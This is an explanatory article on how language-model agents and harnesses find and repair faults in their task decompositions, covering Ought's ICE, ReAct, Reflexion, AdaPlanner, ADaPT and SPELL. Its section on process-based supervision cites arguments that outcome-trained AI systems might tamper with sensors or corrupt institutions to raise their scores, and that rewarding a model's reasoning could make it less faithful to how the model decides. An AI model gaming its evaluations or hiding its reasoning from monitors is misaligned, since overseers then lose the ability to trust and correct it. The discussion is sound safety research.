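# Language models that debug and revise their own task decompositions with developer tools

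## How a model splits a task and how the split can be debugged

Task decomposition means dividing a task into smaller steps. A large language model can answer a short question in one go, but it usually works in steps on a longer job, such as building an application or answering a question whose facts are spread across several documents. The model may choose the steps itself, or a programmer may set them in advance. Either way, if a step is missing or has the wrong goal, the result will be wrong even if every other step runs as intended. Programmers have long used tests, debuggers, logs and version control to find similar faults in ordinary software. Researchers and AI companies now let language models use the same tools, so that a model can check its own decomposition for faults and revise it.

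Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, a study of what such rewriting improves, give a small example. Their program answers questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one encyclopedia article. One question turned on who produced the 1981 film *Blow Out*. The program always takes the same steps:

1. It searches a collection of article abstracts, using the question as the query.
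2. A model summarises what came back.
3. The model writes a second query.
4. The program searches again with that query.
5. The model summarises the new pages.
6. The model answers from the two summaries.

The program needed the abstract about George Litto, the producer of *Blow Out*, but never found it in 128 runs. At step 3 the model restated the question, so the search engine, which ranks pages by the words they share with the query, had no new words to match. The program ended by reporting that its sources did not mention the film's producer. In a revised version, the second query used the name found in the first search. That version found the abstract in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

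### Agents, tool calls, harnesses and traces

A language model produces only text, so to run a search or a test it makes a *tool call*, writing the tool's name and inputs in a predefined format. Ordinary code around the model carries out the call if the user's permissions allow it, and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model receives as input. The model then makes another call or gives an answer.

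An *agent* is a language model that repeats this loop until it stops. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) makes the usual distinction between an agent, in which the model decides which actions to take and in what order, and a workflow, in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls in advance. By that standard, the *Blow Out* program is a workflow. Both can have a bad decomposition, so the same debugging methods apply to both.

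The code around the model is called the *harness*. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. For example, Claude Code, a programming product from Anthropic, is a harness for the model Claude. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run, how the system recovers from a failure and when it may stop. A bad choice in any of these can look from outside like a weakness of the model.

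A *trace*, or trajectory, records the inputs, outputs and tool calls of one run. Scoring a run also produces useful text, as Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEPA*, the paper whose two-search program Kim and colleagues adapted. For example, a compiler prints error messages before the scoring code reduces them to a zero. In the *Blow Out* case, a reader can compare the two queries in the trace and see that the second search added nothing. The final answer alone would suggest that the collection lacked the page.

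Debugging how a model splits a task is harder than debugging ordinary software for two reasons. The model samples its output, so a run that failed may succeed when repeated with the same input. The model's parameters also do not change during use, so whatever it works out about its mistake in one conversation is lost in the next unless a file or the harness keeps it.

### Where the decomposition is kept

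The simplest form of decomposition is a written plan or to-do list. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes a run of about 25 hours in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built a design tool from an empty repository. A plan file divided the work into milestones, each small enough for one pass through the agent's loop. Each milestone had acceptance criteria and commands to check them, and if a check failed, the agent had to fix the fault before moving on. A plan like this is easy to read and change, but because it is only text, the model may not follow it. Choi added a separate file of instructions telling the agent to treat the plan as the source of truth.

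*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes another limit. Keeping a plan in a file makes it durable and lets people review it, but the agent usually still commits to one course, so any error in the original plan persists.

A decomposition can also be *plan code*, a program that the model writes for the task. Anthropic calls this dynamic workflows in Claude Code. Claude writes a script that starts and coordinates many subagents, each with a piece of the work, and the user can read and rerun the script. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* explains that, by default, the model has to plan and execute in the same context window, which works for many coding tasks but can break down on long ones. Code fixes the order of the steps more firmly than a to-do list does, because the computer executes the loops and conditions as written.

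It also changes what information reaches the model. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* notes that when a model calls tools one at a time, each call requires a full pass through the model, and the intermediate results accumulate in the context. In the alternative that Anthropic documents, Claude writes Python that calls the tools as functions, and only the final output enters the context. This saves space, but the model can't detect an error in an intermediate result unless the code logs that result.

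The last form of decomposition is the harness's control flow, the order in which its code calls the model and the tools. The six steps of the *Blow Out* program are an example. The program runs the same two searches for every question, with no planning when a question arrives. This decomposition is easy to overlook because it never appears in the conversation as a plan that someone could question.

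### Four questions for developer tools

A developer tool is a program for testing, inspecting, stepping through, logging or undoing the work of another program. Here it helps to sort these tools by the question each is used to answer.

| Question | Tools | Use in the *Blow Out* program |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run fail? | Tests, type checkers, plan validators | Compare the answer with the known one |
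| Where did it fail? | Traces, logs, debuggers | Read the two queries side by side |
| Would a change have helped? | Replay from a saved state | Keep the first search's results, put in a new second query, run the remaining steps |
| How can one undo a change? | Version control | Restore the earlier instruction for the second query |

*Verifiers* are tools outside the model that detect failure by checking whether a result is right. Their coverage varies widely. A type checker catches a narrow class of errors in any program, a test catches the errors its writer thought of, and a plan validator checks before anything runs whether each step's preconditions will hold when the plan reaches that step. HotpotQA supplies a reference answer to every question, but a user who asks a new question has none. That user would have only the program's report that its sources did not mention the producer, which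 might well have been true.

Locating a fault requires more detail than a pass or fail result. A debugger halts a program at a chosen line and displays the values of its variables, while logs record events as the program runs. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI let Codex call such tools. The agent could query the logs, performance metrics and traces of the application it was building, and operate the application through a browser's developer tools. It could then reproduce a bug, apply a fix, restart the application and run the same path again. Instructions such as keeping startup under 800 milliseconds became workable because the agent could measure the startup time itself.

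A developer who reads a trace and suspects that step 3 caused a failure can test that diagnosis with replay, which restores the state just before step 3, changes only that step and lets the rest of the run proceed. The Codex harness provides some of what replay needs. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* explains that the harness saves a conversation's event history and can resume the conversation or fork it into a separate branch. Because the model samples its output, one successful branch proves little, so a fair comparison repeats both the old step and the new one several times. The environment also has to stay the same, because, as Fu and colleagues warn, a failure may otherwise come from a change in the installed software and have nothing to do with the program under test.

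Version control, usually with the program Git, saves successive states of a set of files and can restore any of them. This makes a bad revision easy to undo if it damaged only files, but version control cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. For this reason, Fu and colleagues would require human approval before an agent runs deployment commands, uses credentials or takes other actions that have effects beyond its isolated workspace.

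### The debugging loop

With these tools, a model or a person can repeat five steps: run the task, detect a failure, locate the fault, revise the decomposition and recheck the result. In the *Blow Out* case, the run produces an answer and a trace, and comparing the answer with the reference shows whether it failed. To locate the fault, the model or person works backwards from the missing page to the query that should have found it. They then change how the program writes that query and run the new version, preferably many times and on other questions as well.

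Descriptions of working agents often leave implicit how the agent locates a fault. Choi's account of the Codex loop goes from planning and editing to running tools, observing results and repairing failures. This is enough for much programming, since compiler errors often include the file and line. Decomposition faults are harder to locate. The *Blow Out* program, for example, went wrong at step 3, but nothing visibly failed until step 6.

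Locating a fault also involves deciding whether the mistake is in the execution or the plan. Suppose the second search had returned the page about Litto and the model had left his name out of its summary. That would be a mistake in execution, because the model did the right step badly, and another attempt might succeed. When the program searches twice for the same thing, the mistake is in the plan, and doing the step more carefully will not help.

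The boundary is not always sharp, as the second query shows. Agrawal and colleagues print the original instruction for that step of their two-search program, which asks only for a query, given the question and the first summary. A model that answers with a paraphrase of the question has arguably followed it. The order of the steps was also sensible, but the decomposition did not specify what the second search was for. The revised instruction in *GEPA* explains that the first search has already used the question, that the missing page often concerns something named in the summary, and that the model should "avoid merely paraphrasing the original question". For example, if the first page gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the new query should be about the region. A more capable model might have worked this out from the original instruction, and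 the gap in the plan would then have done no harm.

Repeated runs help distinguish the two kinds of mistake, since an execution mistake tends to appear in only some runs while a fault in the plan recurs. This evidence is not conclusive, because zero successes in 128 independent runs is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The revised program reached the page in 125 runs but gave the right answer in only 122, so at least three runs failed after reaching the page, and those failures look like execution mistakes.

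Another check is to keep the harness and change the model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that three coding harnesses each had a characteristic pattern of failures, and that the same patterns appeared with two different models. One harness, for example, was prone to idle loops and running out of time. A fault that persists when the model changes probably comes from the harness, though two models can share a weakness.

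### Revising one run or every run

An agent can revise its plan *during a task*, for example by adding a third search when it notices that the second was useless. This may save the run, but the next question still starts from the same harness and instruction. Revising *the program* changes the steps that every later task goes through. The *Blow Out* repair was a revision of this kind, produced by harness optimisation, an automatic loop of reading traces and editing harness code.

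A fix to a single run needs less rechecking than a change to the program. The run only has to succeed now, but a change to the program can cause a *regression*, a failure on a task that worked before. For example, the new *Blow Out* query depends on what the first search found, so if that search returns the wrong name, the second search will use it. Finding out how often this happens requires testing the revision on many questions, including some that weren't used to produce it.

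Some systems fall between the two. A script that Claude wrote for one job becomes a small harness when a user reruns it. Lopopolo's team had a similar policy. When Codex struggled with a task, the engineers asked which tool, safeguard or piece of documentation was missing and had Codex add it to the repository so that it would be available in later runs.

### Counting successes over several attempts

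A model can fail a task once and succeed the next time, so a revision may raise the success rate by making the program more reliable on questions it already answers sometimes, or by letting it answer new ones. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these effects. Researchers separate them with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

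To estimate it, one runs the task n times, counts the c successes and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If there are fewer than k failures, no such choice exists and pass@k is 1. For a benchmark, one averages the result over all its tasks. Kim and colleagues take the formula from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues.

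If one of three runs succeeded, the values for pass@2 are n = 3, c = 1 and k = 2. Only one of the three possible pairs of runs consists of two failures, so pass@2 = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, while pass@1 is 1/3. The formula is correct on average as long as the attempts are independent and the program stays the same. Putting the observed success rate into the rule for independent attempts instead gives 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

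For the revised *Blow Out* program, with 122 successes in 128 runs, pass@1 is 95.3% and pass@2 is 99.8%. If success means reaching Litto's page, the original program's estimate is zero for every k up to 128, so more attempts at the old plan did not help on this question. They would have helped a good deal on a question that the old plan answered correctly one time in ten, because ten independent attempts would include at least one right answer about 65% of the time. The user would still need a verifier to identify a right answer.

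## People debugging language-model programs, and the forecast that models would take over

In 2022 people ran the debugging loop by hand. A programmer or designer split a task into prompts, read the model's output at each step and rewrote the prompt that had gone wrong. Researchers called such a sequence a *chain*, because the output of one model call goes into the input of the next. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) had 20 people do a task twice with the same model, once using a chain and once using a single text box. With the text box, participants reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time on average, compared with 36% for the chain. With the chain, they checked individual steps, much as programmers write unit tests, to trace a bad final result to its cause.

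Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *PromptChainer*, built an editor with more of a programmer's usual tools: single-step tests, a log of each step's output, and breakpoints where the user could correct an output before the next step received it. One of the four people who tried it wanted a generated story to finish with "The End" and put those words in the outline. The next step, which turned each outline point into a paragraph, wrote "The End The End The End". The participant could see what had happened but needed some help from the facilitator to fix it by adding the words with ordinary code at the end of the chain.

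### The workflow and its trace viewer

Ought, a research lab that was building Elicit, an AI assistant for reading scientific literature, turned this kind of repair into a procedure. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe five steps:

1. Start with a minimal decomposition. To find out what placebo a clinical trial used, for example, a program can pick the most relevant section of the paper and then have a model answer from it.
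2. Run the program on many inputs with known answers.
3. Score the results, by hand or with a model.
4. Inspect the inputs and outputs of each subtask to find where the failures began.
5. Improve the failing subtask by splitting it further, giving it more context, or changing its prompt or settings.

The developer repeats steps 2 to 5 until the program performs well or the time and money run out.

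For step 4 the team wrote the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source debugger for Python programs that call language models. The developer marks the functions to record, and ICE saves their inputs and outputs, including prompts and model responses, along with any other values the developer wants to keep. A browser page shows the run as a tree of function calls in order of execution. The developer can also sort and filter a table of all the calls to any one function, and a third pane shows the inputs, outputs and source code of a selected call. ICE colours the parts of a prompt that the program filled in to distinguish them from the fixed template.

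If the program names the wrong placebo, the developer opens the tree, finds the call that chose a paragraph and reads that paragraph. If the paragraph doesn't describe the placebo, the selection step failed; otherwise, the fault is in the step that wrote the answer.

The documentation for Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* defines a *recipe* as a decomposition that would produce a good overall answer if a person did each step well in isolation. People, models or a mixture of the two could carry out the steps of the same recipe. In principle, this makes it possible to separate a bad plan from bad execution, because if a recipe still fails when careful people carry it out, the plan is faulty.

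### Three case studies

All three studies started from the method Elicit used at the time. A small model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, answered using the top-ranked paragraph. The prompt and answer together were limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), so many papers were too long to include in full.

| Task | Test set | Baseline | Final program | Edits that helped |
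|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 trials | 71% | 98% | Question every paragraph and combine the answers |
| Describe the placebo | 20 trials | 25% | 65% | Answer from several top-ranked paragraphs |
| Report how well participants adhered to the treatment | 135 answers | 53% | 70% | Select paragraphs with a larger model; add worked examples to the prompt |
| Answer questions about natural language processing (NLP) papers | 100 questions | 38% | 69% | The same two edits as for adherence |

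On the first task, the baseline misclassified 14 trials, all of which had used a placebo. Every error came from the choice of paragraph. For ten trials, the chosen paragraph had no evidence of a placebo, and for the other four, it mentioned a placebo without fully describing it. The team then wrote a program that imitated how they read trials themselves. One branch listed the groups of participants and checked whether any was a placebo group. The other checked whether each paragraph indicated a placebo and combined the answers.

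Accuracy rose to 98%. The traces showed that almost all of the improvement came from the second branch, which the scores alone would not have revealed. Whenever the first branch tentatively found a placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known which group they were in, and so answered "unclear". In one run printed in the paper, it did this even though the placebo and the drug came in identically labelled bottles.

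A much simpler program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same task, with just two fewer trials correct. It scored only 10% on descriptions, where the relevant facts are often scattered through a paper. The decomposition was worth the effort for descriptions, though the rise from 25% to 65% is eight more correct answers out of 20.

The adherence study is the clearest example of the diagnosis. In 51 of its 64 errors, the baseline answered "not mentioned" although the paper gave the information, and in all 51 the selected paragraph lacked it. When the team supplied the right paragraphs and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%. Most of the available improvement would therefore come from selecting better paragraphs, but even perfect selection would leave nearly a quarter of the answers wrong.

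The new selector used text-davinci-002 itself. For each paragraph, the program measured how probable the model found the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" as a reply:

score = exp((1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens of that sentence, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The score is the geometric mean of those probabilities, and a low score means the paragraph probably contains an answer. The share of relevant paragraphs the program found rose from 0.09 to 0.76, and accuracy on adherence rose to 61%.

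The traces also showed faults in the answering step. For example, a paper might report good adherence and then give figures, which the model would leave out. Adding worked examples of full answers to the prompt brought accuracy to 70%. Two other edits addressed real faults but failed. Adding a second pass to discard redundant paragraphs, or rewriting paragraphs to include missing context, left accuracy at 54%, lower than with the new selector alone.

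The adherence gain is less impressive than it looks. The papers gave the information for only 56 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, more than the baseline, which behaved much like such a program. It is also unclear how strictly the team kept the test sets separate. Reppert and colleagues describe them as held out and say that the idea for the placebo repair came from reading validation papers. But the 14 and 64 failures in their diagnoses exactly match the error counts implied by the baseline's test scores. If the developers studied those failures before choosing their edits, the final scores are somewhat too high.

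The results on NLP questions are better evidence that the repairs were general. The team tried two repairs from the adherence study, the new selector and worked examples, on QASPER, a dataset of questions that NLP practitioners had asked about papers in their field. The selector raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and worked examples, now drawn from QASPER, raised it to 69%. Discarding redundant paragraphs again made the results slightly worse.

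The developers always had the correct answers. QASPER includes them, and for the clinical trials two hired workers wrote answers separately before someone at Ought settled on a final version. The improved programs also called the large model many more times than the baseline did, and no comparison gave the baseline the same amount of computation. The case studies therefore can't show how much of the gain came from finding the fault rather than from using more computation on each question.

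### Why Ought wanted visible steps

Ought had another motive besides accuracy. When Ought (2022) released ICE with a tutorial in October 2022, it said its aim was to advance *process-based supervision*. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who also co-wrote *Iterated Decomposition*, had made the case for this approach that April in an essay for Ought, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They described a process-based system as one made of steps that people can understand and supervise directly, whereas an outcome-based system learns as a whole from scores on its final results.

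One argument for the second kind is that some results arrive too late to learn from. Nobody can train a model on the 30-year effects of a policy, but a person can judge whether each step of a forecast is sound. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers trusted because they understood its plan and parts well. The other argument is that a capable system trained on outcomes has an incentive to raise its evaluations by any means that works, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. People may be able to prevent this if they understand what each part of the system does and why.

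The essay concedes that end-to-end training can almost always improve a given metric but makes the separate parts harder to interpret. Its authors hoped that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by having one component reject changes that blurred the roles of the others. A reader objected that the people running such a system would have little reason to include that rule and strong pressure to optimise for the final result. The reader thought modular systems might win instead because many applications could share the cost of training a common part.

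Another objection is that the visible steps may not be the whole process. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a critique of the idea, describes it as conflating "a plan and a hope". Developers can have a model print sensible steps, but they can only hope that nothing more dangerous is happening inside it. Reppert and colleagues offer a partial answer. When a model writes out its reasoning and then answers in the same call, nobody can verify that the answer required the reasoning. But if a separate call receives the reasoning and no other information that would let it solve the task directly, the reasoning must have been part of the cause of its answer. Developers can then see how one call affects the next, but still not what happens inside each call.

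Training has since relied more on outcomes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering and mostly reward the final result. People can often find signs of misbehaviour by reading that reasoning. But rewarding the reasoning itself, for example for being inoffensive, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Korbak and colleagues also think some forms of process supervision could make models safer, so they leave the trade-off open. Their warning concerns training, whereas the developers in Ought's case studies read the steps to repair the program around the model.

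### Six conditions for automation

Reppert and colleagues expected that models would eventually create the decompositions, analyse the errors and adapt the programs, with little or no human help. Without tools that worked at scale, they thought, outcome-based training would "crush" process supervision on performance. They listed six pieces of work that automation would need:

1. **Faster iteration.** Programmers can automate a new, complex task by improving its decomposition many times a day.
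2. **More complex decompositions.** Almost all programs at the time had a simple structure, even those that made hundreds of model calls.
3. **Better developer tools.** These lead quickly from a bad result to its source, and from there to a proposed repair.
4. **Developer tools that machines can use.** Models can then learn to do the diagnosis and the improvement.
5. **A weaker boundary between designing a task and executing it.** Decomposition, debugging and iteration can then happen while the task runs.
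6. **Lower cost.** Distillation, which trains a cheaper model to imitate an expensive process, and other savings make decompositions competitive with a single end-to-end run.

Apart from "many iterations per day", the list sets no thresholds. Its authors hoped that people could always, in principle, understand how models solved complex tasks, even if machines did almost all the work. That depends on whether people can follow the machines' revisions. Ought did not do most of this work itself. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation and transferred most of its staff there.

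The fourth condition has two parts, access to debugging tools and learning to use them, which may not be met at the same time. ICE displayed its traces in a browser for a person to click through, whereas *CIll* (2026), a system for verifying hardware designs, lets a model use tool calls to search a trace for the signals it needs instead of reading the whole file. A model that can call a debugger may still use it badly, so evidence of learning would be that the model finds the faulty subtask more often with the tool, improves with training or experience, and makes repairs that raise scores on held-out tasks.

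The third condition was still not fully met, even for people, in November 2026. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users said that logs showed failed commands and compilation errors but not how earlier steps had led to them. They had to work out the causes themselves.

The fifth condition removes the known answers that Ought's developers used to check each revision in the case studies. An automatic version of the same workflow can keep that check, but an agent that revises its plan during a new task usually has no known answer to check against. Reppert and colleagues note in an appendix that without the correct answer, one can judge a process only "by its own logic and consistency".

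In each of the 51 missed adherence answers, the selected paragraph did not contain the information, and the program replied that it was not mentioned. Those two steps agree, so inspecting them may reveal little. To catch the error while the task was running, a model would have had to doubt the selection and search again, without knowing whether there was anything to find. Searching harder also risks false positives. The final adherence program cut the false reports of "not mentioned" from 51 to 18, but the number of times it reported adherence information that the paper did not contain rose from 6 to 12.

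## Revising a plan while the task is running

Even without an answer key, an agent sees the result of each action, such as an error message or an empty drawer. From 2022 onwards, researchers built agents that use these results to revise their plans. Many tested their agents on ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated households. The player types commands such as "go to desk 1" and reads a reply of a line or two. The tasks are small chores, such as examining a mug under a desk lamp, and a household can have more than 50 places to look.

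### ReAct and its unwritten plan

*ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) lets a model produce two kinds of output, actions and thoughts. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought is free text that doesn't affect the environment but stays in the context, where the model can read it before its next step. The model can use thoughts to split the goal into subgoals, note which ones it has finished or change its approach. It learns this format from a few worked examples in the prompt.

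ReAct solved 71% of 134 ALFWorld games with the best of six prompts, and 57% on average. The best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, solved 37%. Yao and colleagues also tried a version whose thoughts covered only the state of the household and what remained to be done. It solved 53% with its best prompt, and the model often made mistakes about when a subgoal was finished or which one came next.

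*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts caused the gain. In its experiments, success depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even using synonyms in the examples affected the results. This objection could apply to Yao and colleagues' prompts, because they had written separate examples for each of the six types of chore.

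ReAct also has no separate plan to repair. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) point out in *ADaPT* that the model has to keep track of the whole plan implicitly while it chooses each action. If an action fails, there is no record of which subgoal it served or which later steps depended on it. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed runs on HotpotQA and attributed 47% to reasoning errors. Frequently, the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and couldn't get out of the loop. They suspected that this happened partly because the model always chose the most probable next word.

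### Reflexion: a written lesson for the next attempt

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, kept ReAct for choosing actions and added a loop around it:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. In ALFWorld this can be a simple rule that flags a failure if the agent gets the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or takes more than 30 actions.
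3. A model reads the trace and the verdict, and writes down what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The program saves this lesson, resets the environment and starts again with the lesson in the prompt. It keeps at most the last three lessons.

Shinn and colleagues show one run of the mug-and-lamp chore. The agent finds a mug on desk 1, which also has a lamp on it. It takes the mug to desk 2. That desk has no lamp, but the agent writes that it has found one and twice tries to switch it on. The game returns "Nothing happens" and the attempt fails.

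According to the written lesson, the agent failed because it did the steps in the wrong order, and it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. The lesson also includes the lamp's location, desk 1. On the second attempt the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

Shinn and colleagues present this as a corrected plan, but the diagnosis looks wrong. Both objects were on the same desk, so the order hardly mattered. The mistake was trying to use a lamp that wasn't there. The note about where the lamp was helped, but only because the reset put everything back in the same place.

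With the rule-based evaluator, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 games within 12 attempts, counting a game as solved once any attempt had succeeded. A ReAct agent that retried without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 percentage points lower, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. Shinn and colleagues say that memory helped the agent identify an early mistake and also search a room thoroughly over several attempts. Better diagnosis may therefore explain only part of the gain, because keeping track of a search is closer to record-keeping.

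The method failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products. After four attempts at 100 shopping requests, the agent showed no sign of improvement, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

For programming tasks, Reflexion checked each solution with up to six tests that the model wrote itself. With GPT-4, Reflexion raised the success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, the rate fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The self-written tests account for much of the difference. Of the solutions that passed all of them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. The agent never tries to repair these wrong solutions because it submits a solution as soon as it passes.

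The tests also rejected correct solutions, which made up 40% of the rejections on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues consider this the less serious error, because the model may identify the test as wrong and leave its code unchanged.

Reflexion also reports results with parts of the method removed, on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full method solved 68%. The rate was 60% with tests but no written lessons, and 52% with lessons but no tests, because the model kept editing code that already worked. This suggests that the lessons need a reliable signal of failure, though each eight-point difference is only four problems.

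Reflexion revises the plan between attempts, so it needs a task that can be restarted. Developers have since adapted it to revise the plan during a run. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a combination of ReAct and Reflexion in which the evaluator scores the run after every action, and the model writes a new plan into memory whenever the score is failing.

### AdaPlanner: resuming from a failed assertion

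Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaPlanner*, wanted the agent to repair its plan without losing the work it had already done. They express the difference from ReAct in symbols. Let g be the goal, cₜ everything the agent has seen and done by step t, and P₀ the initial plan. An agent like ReAct chooses its next action aₜ from a distribution

π(aₜ | g, cₜ, P₀)

so new observations change the action but not the plan. An agent that revises its plan draws a new one from

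ρ(Pₜ | g, cₜ, Pₜ₋₁)

This slightly understates what ReAct can do, since its thoughts can change the plan in words. But ReAct has no written plan Pₜ₋₁ to compare with Pₜ.

In AdaPlanner the plan is a Python function. Comments divide it into numbered subgoals, and each subgoal ends with an assertion, a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. As long as the assertions hold, the program runs as written, calling the model only to extract details from the game's text, such as the number of the lettuce on the countertop. If an assertion fails, the system does the following:

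1. It produces a report. In ALFWorld this gives the agent's location, the object it is holding and its last three interactions with the game.
2. The model rewrites the whole plan in the light of the report.
3. By comparing the old and new plans, it picks the subgoal from which to resume.
4. The new program continues from there, with the saved variables and the household as the agent left it.

In the mug-and-lamp chore, an AdaPlanner plan might assert at the end of its third subgoal that the lamp is on. That assertion would fail at desk 2. The report would show the agent at desk 2 holding the mug, so the new plan could resume at the third subgoal and skip the search for the mug. But the report's three interactions might not include the one in which the agent saw the lamp on desk 1. Unless a variable held the lamp's location, the agent would have to look for the lamp again.

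Sun and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent tries to clean a lettuce away from the sink. The revised plan adds a trip to the sink and resumes at step 3. The method depends on the model writing the right assertions, since a condition that no assertion checks can't trigger a repair.

AdaPlanner improved on the success rates of the strongest earlier methods by 3.73% on ALFWorld and 4.11% on MiniWoB++, a set of simulated computer tasks. It used half as many samples on ALFWorld and 600 times fewer on MiniWoB++.

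Sun and colleagues credit only one earlier system, DEPS, with revising its whole plan, and DEPS first had to train a plan selector on a large amount of task-specific data. Their own system, AdaPlanner, saves successful plans as examples for later tasks, but only after checking that they raise the success rate. They added this check because a plan repaired during one run may contain details that are true only of that run. Voyager, another 2023 agent, similarly built a library of skills that the model had written.

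### ADaPT: splitting a subtask only when it fails

In Prasad and colleagues' method, an executor model working in the ReAct style first tries the whole task without a plan, then outputs "task completed" or "task failed". If the output is "task failed", a planner model divides the task into steps, typically three to five, and joins them with AND if all are necessary or OR if any one would do. Each step then goes through the same procedure, so a step that fails is split again, up to a fixed depth.

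For the mug and lamp, the executor would report failure at desk 2. The planner might then write "find and take the mug" AND "find and use the lamp". If the second step failed, the planner could split it into trying desk 1 OR desk 2 OR the shelves. This search would find the lamp without any model diagnosing the first failure, because ADaPT handles every failure as if the step were too large.

Prasad and colleagues keep the plans short because the agent doesn't yet know where things are, so a ten-step plan would rest on guesses. They compared ADaPT with other methods using GPT-3.5 on 134 ALFWorld games, 100 WebShop requests and 200 tasks in TextCraft, which they built. The TextCraft tasks involve crafting Minecraft items whose ingredients may need crafting first.

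| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Plan once, then execute | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| ReAct with retries | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Agents that wrote a plan and stuck to it did no better than ReAct on ALFWorld and much worse on WebShop. An explicit plan seems to help little in these tasks if the agent can't change it.

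ReAct's score of 43.3% is far below the 71% that Yao and colleagues reported, partly because Prasad and colleagues used a different model and a prompt that didn't reveal the type of chore. The figures are comparable only within the table, and even there the methods' budgets weren't matched. The retry and Reflexion agents got three or four attempts, equal to ADaPT's maximum depth, but each split in ADaPT creates several new subtasks for the executor. Some of ADaPT's advantage may come from the additional calls.

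ADaPT also relies on the executor to report its own failures accurately. The executor's reports closely matched the environment's success signal on these tasks, but they may not on others.

### Letting the model write the loop

In all three designs a programmer wrote the loop. ADaPT's planner chooses the subtasks, for example, but fixed code determines when to call it and how deep it can go. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, hands this part to the model as well. The model's output is a program, and the program contains the next call to the model, including the text that this call will receive:

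self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))

Here *complete* asks the model to continue the text, and *eval* runs the result as code. With these, the model can write an ordinary agent loop, drop old tool results from its context, or send subtasks to copies of itself. O'Connor proves that the model could in principle set up any computable control flow that a programmer might otherwise have hard-coded in the harness.

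Each new program begins with the text of the previous one, so running it naively would repeat every earlier tool call. AdaPlanner solved a similar problem with its saved variables. To prevent the repetition, O'Connor designed SPELL, a language in which only the last expression of a program can affect the outside world. Once the model adds more code, the earlier expression becomes inert data.

Existing models could use SPELL without special training. O'Connor ran GPT-5.4 in SPELL and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line harness, on 300 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. At medium reasoning effort, SPELL fixed 171 and Codex CLI fixed 172. At high effort, SPELL still fixed 171, while Codex CLI fixed 185. On AppWorld, which tests the use of simulated apps, SPELL scored 42.1% and Codex CLI scored 63.2%.

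The models made little use of their freedom and mostly rebuilt the familiar loop of one model call per turn. They departed from it mainly by discarding old tool results, which helped cut token use on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from about 51 million to 7 million at medium effort. O'Connor saw only two attempts to delegate work to other agents, and both probably did harm.

Lack of ability only partly explains this. When O'Connor asked GPT-5.4 to collect sealed bids from three copies of itself and pick the highest, it succeeded in all eight trials. On harder versions of such exercises, in which the copies worked asynchronously, it succeeded in only 9 of 24 trials, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22. O'Connor suggests that training models on SPELL might lead them to use such control flow on ordinary tasks too.

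### Plan files and checkpoints in coding agents

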